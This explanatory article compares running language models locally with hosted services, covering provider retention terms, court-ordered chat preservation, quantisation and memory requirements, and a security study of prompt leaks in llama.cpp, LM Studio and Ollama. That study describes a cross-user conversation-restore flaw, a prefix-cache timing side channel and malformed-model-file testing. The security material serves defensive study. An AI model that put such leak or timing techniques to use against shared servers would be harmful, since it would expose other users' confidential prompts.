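# Running language models locally or on your own servers: privacy, auditability and independence from providers

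## What running a language model yourself involves

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it calculates which fragment of text (a *token*, usually a word or part of a word) is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Most people use these models through a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs them in data centres and sends the answers back over the internet. But anyone with a copy of a model and a machine with enough memory can run it at home or in the office, so that no outside company needs to see the prompt.

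Running a language model on an ordinary computer became practical in March 2023. Meta had released its LLaMA model with code that required NVIDIA graphics hardware, and the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, a small program that could run the model on a MacBook. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about the field, credits the release of llama.cpp with starting the local-model movement. That same month, he ran a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on his own laptop from a file of about 4 GB. By June 2026, Gerganov was using a 27-billion-parameter model on his own machines almost daily for small coding jobs. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that anyone can download.

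Such a download consists mostly of *weights*, also called parameters, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. *Inference* means running the trained model to get output from a prompt. Anyone with the weights and enough memory to load them can do this without the developer's involvement.

In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call a model closed if outsiders can only send it requests over a network, open-weight if the developer publishes the weights, and open-source if the developer also shares the training data and code. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models are open-source in this sense. Most well-known downloadable models, including Kimi K3, are only open-weight, so users can run and modify them but cannot inspect the data and code used to train them.

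*Local deployment* means running a model on your own laptop or phone. *Self-hosting* means running it on servers that an organisation controls, bought or rented. In a *hosted service*, another company, the *provider*, runs the model.

### One prompt, two routes

Suppose a solicitor pastes a client's letter into a chat window and asks for a summary. With a hosted service, her browser encrypts the text so that her internet company can't read it on the way to the provider's data centre. A server there decrypts it, checks her account, and adds the earlier turns of the conversation and the provider's standing instructions. Automated filters may scan the text for forbidden uses. Then an inference server runs the model, and the answer travels back the same way. Once decrypted, the letter is readable on machines she doesn't control.

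A request often passes through more companies than the one named on the screen. The firm that makes the chat window may pay another firm to run the model, perhaps through a broker such as OpenRouter, which passes requests on to competing hosts. When Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers already offering the model on OpenRouter. So the letter could easily cross three companies' servers before the solicitor sees a summary.

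On the laptop, she has installed Ollama, a program that runs models, and she types into Raycast, a launcher application with a chat window. Raycast sends the letter to the Ollama server at 127.0.0.1, port 11434, the default address given in Ollama's *FAQ*. That address always means "this computer", so the request passes between two programs without going over a network. Ollama finds the weights in a folder on the disk and loads them into memory, unless they are still there from an earlier question (by default it unloads a model after five minutes). It adds markers where the user's words begin and end, and splits the text into tokens.

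The model first processes the whole letter, then writes the summary one token at a time. *LM-METER* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for timing this work on phones, describes how the model produces each token. The model turns the latest token into a list of numbers, compares it with a stored record of every earlier token, passes the result through its layers, picks the next token and adds to the record. On a Google Pixel 8 Pro, a very small model with half a billion parameters produced about 17 tokens a second. On the solicitor's laptop, the words appear in the Raycast window, and no outside party has received the letter.

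Outsiders wrote everything that handled the text, though: the model, the converted copy of its weights, Ollama, Raycast and the graphics driver. In a March 2026 comment that Willison reprints, Gerganov described "a long chain of components" from different parties, very probably broken somewhere in some subtle way. He was talking about poor answers from coding tools, but the chain also matters for privacy, because any program in it that handles readable text could send that text elsewhere.

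Some programs that run models locally also use the provider's servers by design. According to Raycast's *Local Models* page, some tools, such as image generation, still have to run on the company's servers. Since September 2025, Ollama has offered larger models in its cloud, which a user starts with the same command as a local one. In the example in Ollama's *Cloud models* (2025), the only visible difference is that the model's name ends in "-cloud". Users can switch off the cloud features in a settings file.

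### Who holds, reads, changes and cuts off

Between the laptop and the hosted chat there are mixed arrangements, and they split control differently.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can read the prompts | Who can change the model | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own device | The user | The user, and any person or program with access to the device | The user | Nobody from outside, once the file is on the disk |
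| Own server | The organisation | The organisation's administrators | The organisation | The organisation |
| Rented server | The organisation, on the cloud company's machine | The organisation's administrators; in principle also the cloud company | The organisation | The organisation or the cloud company |
| Open-weight model on another company's service | The provider, and anyone else who downloads them | The provider, and any broker or app maker in between | The provider | The provider, though the customer can take the same model elsewhere |
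| Closed model under zero data retention | The developer, or a cloud company it licenses | The provider, while it processes the request | The developer or provider | The developer or provider |

Running a model on a rented server counts as self-hosting because the organisation installs the model, picks the version and keeps the logs. However, the cloud company controls the physical machine and can suspend the account. How far it could look inside the machine depends on the type of server and on the contract.

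Public weights don't protect a user's privacy if someone else runs the model. Moonshot developed Kimi K3, but NVIDIA offers it as a trial service under NVIDIA's own terms, and NVIDIA receives any prompt sent there. Because the weights are public, a customer can switch to another host of the same model or download the weights if the provider raises its prices or closes the account.

*Zero data retention* is a contractual promise not to store prompts and responses after processing a request. Element Labs, which makes the desktop program LM Studio, has a privacy policy that commits it and the outside companies running the models to "Zero Data Retention or substantially equivalent terms" for its optional cloud features (LM Studio, 2026). The text still reaches those companies, and customers must rely on the contract because they have no simple way to check from outside that the text was deleted.

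The last column of the table shows what is physically possible, but a licence can restrict lawful use even when the file is on the user's own disk. Willison reports that Kimi K3's licence requires a business to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially if it sells access to models and its group revenue exceeds 20 million US dollars over twelve months. That clause would not apply to a law firm running the model for its own staff.

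### How much memory a model needs

Whether somebody can run a given model at all is mostly a question of memory, because the computer normally has to load all the weights. The estimate is simple:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers have usually published weights at 16 bits each. At that precision, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 70 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 140 billion bytes, or 140 GB, of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. *Quantisation* means storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the same model needs 35 GB, which a well-equipped desktop can hold.

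Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software has to round the weights. A common method divides them into small blocks and gives each block a scale factor. If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.234 is stored as the whole number 2, and during inference the software multiplies 2 by 0.1 to get 0.2. This leaves every weight slightly wrong, but if the errors are small and random enough, the model's answers should change little.

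Real files are larger than the formula's result because they also store scale factors. In MXFP4, the format Moonshot chose for Kimi K3, every 32 weights share one 8-bit scale, so each weight takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) lists the same value for the standard format. Q4_K_M, a popular "4-bit" setting in llama.cpp, also keeps some parts of the model at higher precision and averages about 4.9 bits per weight. The table compares the formula's results with the file sizes that the guide to llama.cpp's *quantize* tool gives for Meta's Llama 3.1 models.

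| Model | Formula, 16 bits | Formula, 4 bits | Actual "4-bit" file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 4.9 GB |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 43.1 GB |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 810 GB | 203 GB | 249.1 GB |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | 1.56 TB |

For Kimi K3, the scale factors bring 1.4 TB up to about 1.49 TB. The remaining gap is probably a small share of weights that Moonshot left at higher precision; keeping about 2 per cent of the weights at 16 bits would be enough to explain it. Developers often do this because rounding some parts of a model does much more damage than rounding others. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's engineers estimated the damage each format would do to each part, then searched for the combination with the least total damage within a fixed average number of bits. The final layer, which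 turns the model's internal result into scores for the next token, accounted for nearly half of the sensitivity to 4-bit storage.

The *experts* held up comparatively well, and in the largest models they contain most of the weights. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel sub-networks and sends each token through only a few. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, the model uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time. This greatly reduces computation but saves no memory, because the next token may need different experts and, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, all of them have to stay loaded. Kimi K3 therefore needs a data-centre server. A rich enthusiast could just about run its predecessor, Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion parameters. Willison (2025) passes on a developer's report of a 4-bit version running on two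 Macs with 512 GB of memory each. The formula gives 500 GB for that version, so a single Mac would have had almost no memory to spare.

According to *Concept Deep Dive*, a guide from the French model developer Mistral AI, rounding to 8 bits loses little or no quality, 6 bits is still good, and most models degrade considerably only below 4 bits. This is a rule of thumb, and the loss varies with the model and the rounding method. Moonshot avoided part of the loss by applying the rounding during the later stages of Kimi K3's training, which let the weights adapt. Kimi K3's 4-bit file is the original release, whereas a 4-bit Llama is a reduced copy that someone made from a 16-bit model.

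Smaller weights also speed up answers. In tests that llama.cpp's developers published for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, generation rose from 29 tokens a second at 16 bits to 72 with Q4_K_M, while reading the prompt became slightly slower. Generation speeds up because the machine has to fetch the weights from memory for every new token, which takes most of the time. Prompt reading depends less on this fetching because the machine can process many tokens in one pass.

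Then there is the conversation itself. The record of earlier tokens that the model consults, called the *key-value cache*, holds two lists of numbers (a key and a value) for every token, in every layer, for every key-value head, a head being one of the parallel units that do the comparing. SitePoint gives the dimensions for Llama 3 70B: 80 layers, and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes

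2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

and a conversation of 32,768 tokens, roughly a short book, takes about 10.7 GB. Together with the 43.1 GB file that makes some 54 GB, half as much again as the 35 GB the simple formula promised.

Each simultaneous user needs a separate cache. Four people holding conversations of that length would fill 43 GB, as much as the weights. Ollama's default limit is 4,096 tokens, so anyone who wants to discuss a long document has to raise the limit and have enough memory for the larger cache. Ollama can also store the cache at 8 bits, which halves its size with a very small loss of precision, according to its developers.

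### The serving software

To use a file of weights, you need a program that loads it and answers requests. Of the four best-known programs, llama.cpp is the most basic. It does the model's calculations in plain C and C++ on almost any hardware, including Apple's chips, ordinary processors and graphics cards from several makers. If a model is too big for the graphics card, llama.cpp can run part of it on the main processor, though this is slower. It reads weights in its own file format, GGUF, and supports quantisation from 8 bits down to 1.5. The company of Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, joined Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in February 2026.

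Ollama mainly manages models. It downloads them by name, keeps them up to date, loads and unloads them, and gives other applications one local address for requests. Users type commands to run it or, as in the solicitor's case, never deal with it directly.

LM Studio is a similar tool in the form of a desktop application, for people who would rather not use a command line. It has a catalogue of models, a chat window and a way to ask questions about one's own documents, and it can use llama.cpp as its engine. Users can chat offline with a model already on the disk. According to the company's *Offline Operation* guide, LM Studio still needs an internet connection to search for models, download models and engines, and check for updates.

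vLLM is for organisations. It came out of a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and PyTorch's *vLLM* page describes it as built for large-scale traffic on data-centre hardware. Its best-known technique concerns the cache. PagedAttention stores each conversation's cache in small blocks wherever there is free memory, so that less space goes to waste and one machine can serve more people at once. A hospital or ministry with hundreds of users would look at vLLM, and a single user with a laptop has little reason to.

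All four can accept requests in OpenAI's format. An application written for OpenAI's service can therefore often switch to a local model after its owner changes the address and the model's name, and it can switch back just as quickly.

The makers of these programs may still learn something about their users when the model runs locally. Ollama's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to collect the app version and request counts, but not the content of prompts. vLLM reports anonymous details of the hardware and configuration by default, and the example on its *Usage Stats Collection* page includes the name of the cloud company.

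### What users hope to control

Many companies and government agencies restrict the use of hosted models for sensitive material. Wang and colleagues attribute this to fear of data leaks, possible breaches of regulation, and a lack of control over where the data is kept. Running the model on one's own hardware is supposed to resolve these concerns, because the organisation then decides whether the software records prompts, how long it keeps them, and who may read them. A hospital may want a complete record for its auditors, while a journalist protecting a source may want none. Van Duijn and colleagues write that local inference "ensures data privacy because prompts never leave the device". That is true of the inference itself, but it is true of the whole system only if every program around the model also keeps prompts on the device.

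Users also want the model to stay the same. A provider can replace or adjust a hosted model without changing its name, and the customer may notice only when the answers differ. A model stored on the user's own disk changes only when someone replaces the file. This matters to a researcher who has to repeat an experiment or a bank that has to explain a decision it made last year.

When users run a model themselves, no provider can suspend their account or filter their requests, so they set the rules of use. But the licence still applies, and the model still refuses what its developer trained it to refuse, though a user with the skill can train these refusals out.

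A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer goes bankrupt, leaves the country or withdraws it, and it can run without an internet connection. However, having a copy does not guarantee access to the next version. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and the larger open-weight models need expensive servers, so users may soon want to replace the model they have.

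## What a hosted provider can see and keep

When a solicitor pastes a client's letter into a hosted chat window, the provider receives more than the letter. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists her name, date of birth and payment details, any files or recordings she uploads, her IP address, her device and browser, her rough location, when she visits and which features she uses. On the Free and Go plans, OpenAI also records which advertisements she looks at and may learn from advertisers what she bought. If she connects her address book, OpenAI uploads her contacts' details, including those of people who have never used ChatGPT.

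An assistant on a phone can collect more. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists call and message logs, installed apps and screen content among the data Google may collect, depending on the permissions and features in use. When Gemini browses the web for someone, Google may also hold the cookies that keep that person logged in to other sites.

An agent is a program in which a model carries out a task by using tools and reading files. It can run on the solicitor's laptop while its model runs at the provider, in which case every file the model needs to read is sent to the provider without anyone pasting it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can work this way. For organisations that use its Compliance API, a channel for retrieving records of staff activity, Anthropic stores transcripts of such sessions for six years by default, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

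A provider could also infer things that the user never wrote. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, from which a model can guess at her job, her health and her relationship with her manager. The researchers built a tool that drew such inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users, who rated 215 of the inferences. The users were more often curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable. They minded much less if the provider used the inferences than if advertisers or outside apps did. These 18 users were willing to upload their chat histories to a research tool, so they are probably more relaxed about privacy than most people. The study also measured what a model could infer, which may be more than OpenAI actually infers.

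### How a stored chat can get out

While a provider has a copy of the text on its servers, staff or contractors may read it, the company may train a model on it, a hacker may steal it, or a court may order the company to hand it over. The longer the company routinely keeps the text, the more time there is for any of this to happen.

Google discloses that human reviewers, some from outside firms, read a subset of Gemini chats, and it asks users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to the outside firms, but a client's letter pasted into a chat still names the client.

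If the model runs on the solicitor's laptop, and the programs around it keep the text there too, no provider has a copy to store, read or train on. A thief can still steal the letter, but has to break into her laptop instead of the provider's servers. A judge can still order her to preserve and produce her own files in a case that involves her, but her chats can't become evidence in a lawsuit against an AI provider, as ChatGPT users' chats did in 2025.

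### Terms for consumers, businesses and programmers

How long a provider keeps a chat depends mostly on the type of account. A consumer account is the ordinary chat app, free or paid. A business account gives an employer's staff a similar app under the employer's contract. An API account lets a customer's own software send prompts straight to the model. These were the normal terms in late 2026:

| Account | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
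|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Trains on chats unless the user opts out; keeps them until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Trains if the user's setting allows it, and may then keep chats for up to 5 years; otherwise as OpenAI | Trains while the "Keep Activity" setting is on; deletes chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period |
| Business | No training by default; removes deleted chats within 30 days | No training without permission; removes deleted chats within 30 days | No use of paying customers' content to improve products |
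| API | No training unless the customer opts in; keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days | No training without permission; deletes prompts and answers within 30 days | No training without permission; caches data for up to 24 hours and may keep suspicious prompts for up to 90 days |

For ordinary ChatGPT users, the 30 days start when they delete a chat. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* lists exceptions for chats that OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons and chats it has already separated from the account. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat FAQ*, "temporary" chats don't appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. When Keep Activity is off, Google stores Gemini chats for only 72 hours and doesn't train on them unless the user sends feedback.

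Providers can keep some chats much longer than their standard retention periods. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company may keep the text for two years and the safety scores for seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. If a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, which is easy to do by accident, Anthropic keeps a copy of the associated data for five years. Both rules also apply to paying organisations. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

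OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* extends the no-training default to its school and healthcare plans as well as the API. However, the employer's administrators can read employees' chats on a business account. Google's promise in its *Gemini Enterprise* terms covers both paid use and the free trial. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, programmers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK get the paid service's data terms even when they use the free quota, while programmers elsewhere have to pay for them.

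Providers can change these terms for existing users. Anthropic used to set itself apart by not training on consumer chats, but in 2025 it announced that it would train on them, including coding sessions, unless users opted out, as Field reported in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. Users of the Free, Pro and Max plans had to choose by 28 September, according to AINews' *Anthropic Privacy Update*, and Anthropic extended retention to as much as five years for those who allowed training. The change applied only to new chats and old ones that users resumed, and business and API customers kept their existing terms.

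A user who has allowed training can later switch the setting off, and Anthropic will then exclude both old and new chats from future training. Anthropic doesn't remove them from training runs already under way or from models it has already trained. Retention periods don't cover trained models, because deleting a file doesn't remove its influence on a model's weights.

### What zero data retention leaves out

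Companies that find 30 days too long can ask the provider to promise zero data retention (ZDR). The provider has to approve the customer, and the promise covers only part of the product.

The biggest gap in zero data retention (ZDR) is what OpenAI calls *application state*, data that a feature has to save to work. A plain chat request under ZDR leaves no stored text. But if the programmer uses OpenAI's service for storing conversations, uploads a contract as a file, or builds a searchable store of documents, OpenAI keeps that material until the customer deletes it, even under ZDR. OpenAI may also keep the prompt's encrypted key-value cache for up to 24 hours to avoid processing the same text again.

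OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material. If the classifier finds a possible match, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, even if the customer has zero data retention (ZDR). Classifiers make mistakes, so a reviewer could end up looking at a medical photograph uploaded by a children's hospital. OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a customer for particular models, with written notice, if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read whatever its classifiers flag.

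Anthropic has similar carve-outs. It may keep flagged text for up to two years, with or without ZDR, and it requires 30-day retention for its most capable models unless it makes an exception. Its API does not block ZDR customers from using features that store data, such as file uploads and batches of requests, and Anthropic treats each such use as the customer's choice to step outside the agreement. Employees can also lose the agreement's protection without noticing. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, an employer's agreement does not cover a programmer who signs in to Claude Code with a personal account.

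Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* largely lists what customers must switch off themselves to prevent Google from storing their data. One of Google's interfaces stores prompts and answers unless the programmer sets "store" to false in each request. For some features, customers can't turn storage off. Google stores search queries and their context for up to three days when the model uses Google Search, and the prompt and answer for 30 days when it uses Google Maps. Google may also log suspicious prompts for its staff to examine, though customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default.

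A careful customer can avoid most of these gaps by using only the basic chat function and checking every setting, but can't avoid the exceptions that the provider's classifiers trigger.

### The New York Times preservation order

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang later ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. She issued the order on 13 May 2025, according to Creative Collaboration's *Judge lifts order requiring OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs* (2025). She wanted to find out whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

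OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused within days. It then went to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who turned it down on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he reasoned it was a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their chats because they had been infringing copyright. The judges treated deletion, which OpenAI presented as a privacy control, as a possible way of losing evidence.

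The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). If one of these users deleted a chat in June, it disappeared from their screen, but OpenAI moved a copy to a separate, restricted store. Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt, as were API customers with ZDR. OpenAI had no stored text from ZDR customers to preserve. It did store Enterprise chats, but the judge said at a hearing on 27 May that the order didn't cover them. ZDR customers were better protected, because another judge could decide to include Enterprise chats.

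On 9 October Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats as of 26 September. OpenAI kept what it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, which it no longer had to hold. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts that the newspaper had flagged, as Willison (2025) notes in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*.

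Another dispute in the same litigation may matter more to ordinary users, because it required OpenAI to hand over their chats. The news organisations wanted to search a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI objected, but on 5 January 2026 Stein upheld the orders to produce them with identifying details removed. He found that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the material, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in March to produce another 88 million logs.

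The 20 million chats date from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), so they were all written months before the preservation order. They were within the plaintiffs' reach because OpenAI ordinarily keeps chats until users delete them. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) puts OpenAI's ordinary holdings at tens of billions of logs. The sample left out business and API customers. For consumers, the preservation order made deletion unreliable for four and a half months.

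### Business know-how

Beyond leaked documents, companies fear that a lab will learn how they work and pass the benefit to competitors, or compete with them itself. This concern became more prominent in the summer of 2026, after Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule. In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned businesses about relying on the leading labs: "You essentially pay for intelligence twice", first in money and then in the proprietary knowledge a company has to reveal to get useful answers. Forlini (2026) reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, gave a similar warning. Both men's companies sell business software that competes with the labs for the same budgets, which is a reason to discount their warnings somewhat.

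OpenAI and Anthropic reply that they do not train on enterprise data unless the customer gives permission, and their published terms confirm this. The security experts in Forlini's article think the labs may still be able to learn how customers operate in subtler ways than training on their text. The terms leave some room for this. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* allows the company to anonymise a customer's data for research or statistics if the contract permits, and any provider can see which features its customers use and how heavily. None of this shows that a lab has copied a customer's methods, and an outsider would have trouble proving whether one has.

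A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't have to settle the question, because the lab that made the model never sees the company's work. Rob Gregory, chief information security officer of the cybersecurity firm Optiv, told Forlini that a company moving to its own servers is "trading control for responsibility".

### A hospital, a law firm and a public body

An organisation that self-hosts can still break privacy law, even if the data never leaves the building, and hosted services can often be lawful. It is therefore wrong to recommend self-hosting, as people often do, on the grounds that it makes an organisation compliant.

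HIPAA, the main US federal law on patient records, allows a hospital to give records to an outside company that signs a *business associate agreement*, a contract that binds the company to protect them. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer one. Anthropic tells customers with this agreement that they don't also need ZDR, because HIPAA calls for safeguards like encryption, access controls and audit logs, but not immediate deletion. The hospital still has to check which features are covered, since Anthropic's agreement excludes Claude Code and OpenAI's excludes live web search.

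If the hospital runs the model in its own server room, it needs no such agreement with a model provider. It still has to assess the risks, train its staff, limit which records each of them can open and log their access. It also has to secure the model server, which the provider would otherwise have done. If the hospital rents the server instead, the cloud company holds patient data and has to sign its own agreement.

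*HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making small local models more reliable, fairly objects that relying on a contract takes legal review, an IT team and a budget for every query, which many organisations lack. It cites rural and independent hospitals, which adopt AI at lower rates than others. But a hospital without the staff to manage a contract will probably also struggle to run a secure server, so the objection is a better argument for running a small model on a single doctor's laptop.

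In 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised that a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a "self-learning" AI tool. A consumer chatbot set to train on users' conversations is an obvious example. A business account with training off avoids this problem, and so does a downloaded model, because answering questions doesn't change its weights. The lawyer's general duty to keep clients' secrets still applies in every case.

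A law firm can fail to protect client confidentiality even when it runs a model entirely on its own hardware. If it trains the model on all its past cases and lets every lawyer use it, the output might reveal one client's negotiating position to a colleague who acts for the other side.

A European public body has to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Alkiek and colleagues mention its limits on sending health data outside the European Union. These limits also apply to other personal data. A transfer can still be lawful if, for example, the European Commission has found that the destination protects data adequately, or if the contract contains clauses that the Commission has approved.

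A public body can also pay to keep most of its data in Europe. OpenAI offers a European region where it both stores prompts and runs the model, with a 10 per cent surcharge for its recent models. Account details and usage statistics may still go elsewhere. In the UK region, OpenAI promises only storage, so a British council's prompts may be sent abroad for processing. Data on a regional server can still be subject to foreign court orders. The New York order covered European users' chats until the October agreement released them.

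A public body that hosts a model in its own building avoids the transfer problem, and for a ministry with sensitive files that may be reason enough to do it. The rest of the GDPR still applies. The body needs a legal basis for using people's data, has to tell them about it, and must answer their requests for copies or deletion. It has to appoint a data protection officer and, where the risk to people is high, assess that risk before it starts. It may not keep personal data for longer than it needs. A town hall that saved every resident's letter indefinitely, just in case, would be breaking the law even if it ran the model on its own machine.

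## How prompts leak from a model that runs locally

When the solicitor runs a model on her laptop, no provider has a copy of her client's letter, but the programs around the model may leave copies in memory or on disk. If she shares a server with colleagues, one of them may be able to access her conversations. If the server accepts connections from the internet, a stranger may be able to as well.

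In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) measured these leaks in popular local software. They looked at four points where a prompt's privacy can fail: loading the model file, the computer's memory, the files that chat programs save, and the separation between users of one server.

### Marked prompts

The researchers put a long random code into every prompt, after checking that it did not already occur where they planned to search. They ran the model, then searched for that exact code in memory, saved files or another user's answers. The code was so long that a chance match was practically impossible, so any hit had to come from the marked prompt.

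The tests used four open-weight models that fit on a home computer: Nemotron-3-Nano (4 billion parameters), Gemma-4-E4B (7.5 billion), Qwen3.5 (9 billion) and Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion), all in the Q4_K_M format. The models ran in llama.cpp, LM Studio 0.4.21 and Ollama 0.20.5 on a Linux machine with 16 GB of memory. A collaborator repeated the tests on another server and got matching results. These programs change quickly, so newer versions may behave differently. Ollama, for example, had reached version 0.40.17 by 21 November, according to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026).

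The attacker in the study could be another program running under the same user account, another person with a valid key to a shared server, or someone who supplies a malicious model file. The study assumed that the attacker had not already taken over the computer.

### Malicious model files

The program that runs a model must first read the model file, which usually comes from a stranger. If a deliberately malformed file corrupts the program's memory, whoever made the file might gain control of the program and everything it handles.

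Ibrahim and colleagues made about a hundred malformed files by hand, and llama.cpp rejected all of them. They then used a testing tool to alter valid files for 24 hours, favouring changes that reached new parts of the code. In more than 12 million tests, llama.cpp never crashed, never loaded a malformed file and never made a memory error that the tool could detect.

This is good news, but a day of automated testing covers only some of the possible files. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) reports ten flaws found by reading llama.cpp's code, including the part that interprets model files. Five were still unpatched on 1 June 2026. In two of those five, the server could erase a model from memory while still using it to answer a request. Testing with altered files would not reveal these two flaws, because they depend on two things happening at the same moment.

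Downloading models only from a trusted source is worthwhile on a laptop as much as on a server, because llama.cpp would load a well-formed file without a warning even if somebody had tampered with its weights.

### Old prompts in memory

The results for memory were much worse. After a single answer, the researchers found 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt in the memory of llama.cpp's server. They then had twelve simulated users send prompts to the same running server, one after another, and searched its memory at the end. The memory still held 110 readable copies of text from 11 of the 12 users.

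Ordinary programming leaves copies of a prompt in memory. Several of the steps that prepare a request for the model copy the text. When the text outgrows its space in memory, the program copies it to a larger space and releases the old one. Releasing memory doesn't erase it, so the old text stays there until other data overwrites it.

The researchers tried to fix this by modifying the server to wipe the key-value cache and some of the places where the server kept text. This reduced the number of copies from 110 to 78 and the readable text from 10.8 to 3.4 MB, but they could still recover prompts from 11 of the 12 users. Wiping the cache changed the average response time by less than 0.6 per cent. Finding every copy is the hard part, since a single missed copy is enough to reveal the prompt.

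Using a graphics card didn't keep prompts out of the computer's main memory either. The researchers ran part of Qwen3.5 on one and still found the marked prompts there, because the main processor prepares the text whichever chip runs the model. The prompts were still there after ten idle seconds. After shutting down the server, the researchers found none in the memory it had used, but they did not test whether the physical memory chips still held the text.

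This is a small risk for a solicitor working alone. An attacker would need a program on her laptop that could read another program's memory, and such a program could usually open the client's letter directly. Ubuntu, the version of Linux used in the tests, also by default stops ordinary programs from reading the memory of programs they did not start.

A single break-in to an office server could expose old prompts from many people. It is unclear how far back those prompts would go, because a test with twelve users can't show how long a copy of a prompt survives on a busy machine.

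### LM Studio's log

With its default settings, the tested version of LM Studio also wrote prompts to a plain-text log on the disk, where the researchers could still read them days later. When they turned off the "logSensitiveData" setting, restarted the program and repeated the test, they found no marked prompts in its saved files. Ollama's default settings left none in the files they searched.

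This is the study's most important finding for someone working alone. LM Studio already saves chats on the device, as most users expect, but the log is a separate copy that they probably don't know about. The solicitor might delete a chat and still have the client's letter in the log. Anyone who stole the laptop could read it if the disk was unencrypted. If a backup program copied the log's folder to a cloud service, the letter would end up on another company's servers.

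### Several users on one server

The most serious failure in the study affects only shared servers. llama.cpp's server has an optional feature that saves a conversation's processed state to disk, so the model can resume later without processing it all again. The server can require a key from each user, but it did not check whether the user restoring a conversation had saved it. In the tests, a second user with a valid key could load the first user's conversation in all 200 trials, 50 with each model.

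The person who loads a conversation sees its text only if the model repeats it. When the researchers had models continue the restored conversation, they repeated the first user's secret in 126 of the 200 trials. Gemma and Qwen did so every time, Nemotron in half its trials and Phi-4 in one of 50. An office still could not rely on Phi-4 for protection, because the server had already given the wrong person access to the conversation.

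The second leak between users arises because the server keeps the processed beginnings of earlier prompts and reuses them when a new prompt starts with the same words, so the answer begins sooner. Nemotron produced its first token after 20 milliseconds if the server already had the beginning of the prompt, and after 786 if it didn't. For Gemma, the figures were 318 and 2,998 milliseconds. Someone who shares the server can measure this delay to find out whether anybody has already sent a prompt with a particular opening.

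In the researchers' measurements, the difference separated the two kinds of request perfectly for all four models, even over a real internet connection. In simulations, the separation was still perfect with random network delays of around 100 milliseconds, but became less reliable at 500 milliseconds.

This reveals much less than a restored conversation does, because the attacker has to guess the opening word for word. An attacker is unlikely to reconstruct a client's letter that way. But if every prompt in a law office begins with the client's name, followed by the same page of instructions, a lawyer could find out whether colleagues behind an ethical wall were working for a particular company. The only user of a model doesn't need to worry about either leak.

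### Servers open to the internet

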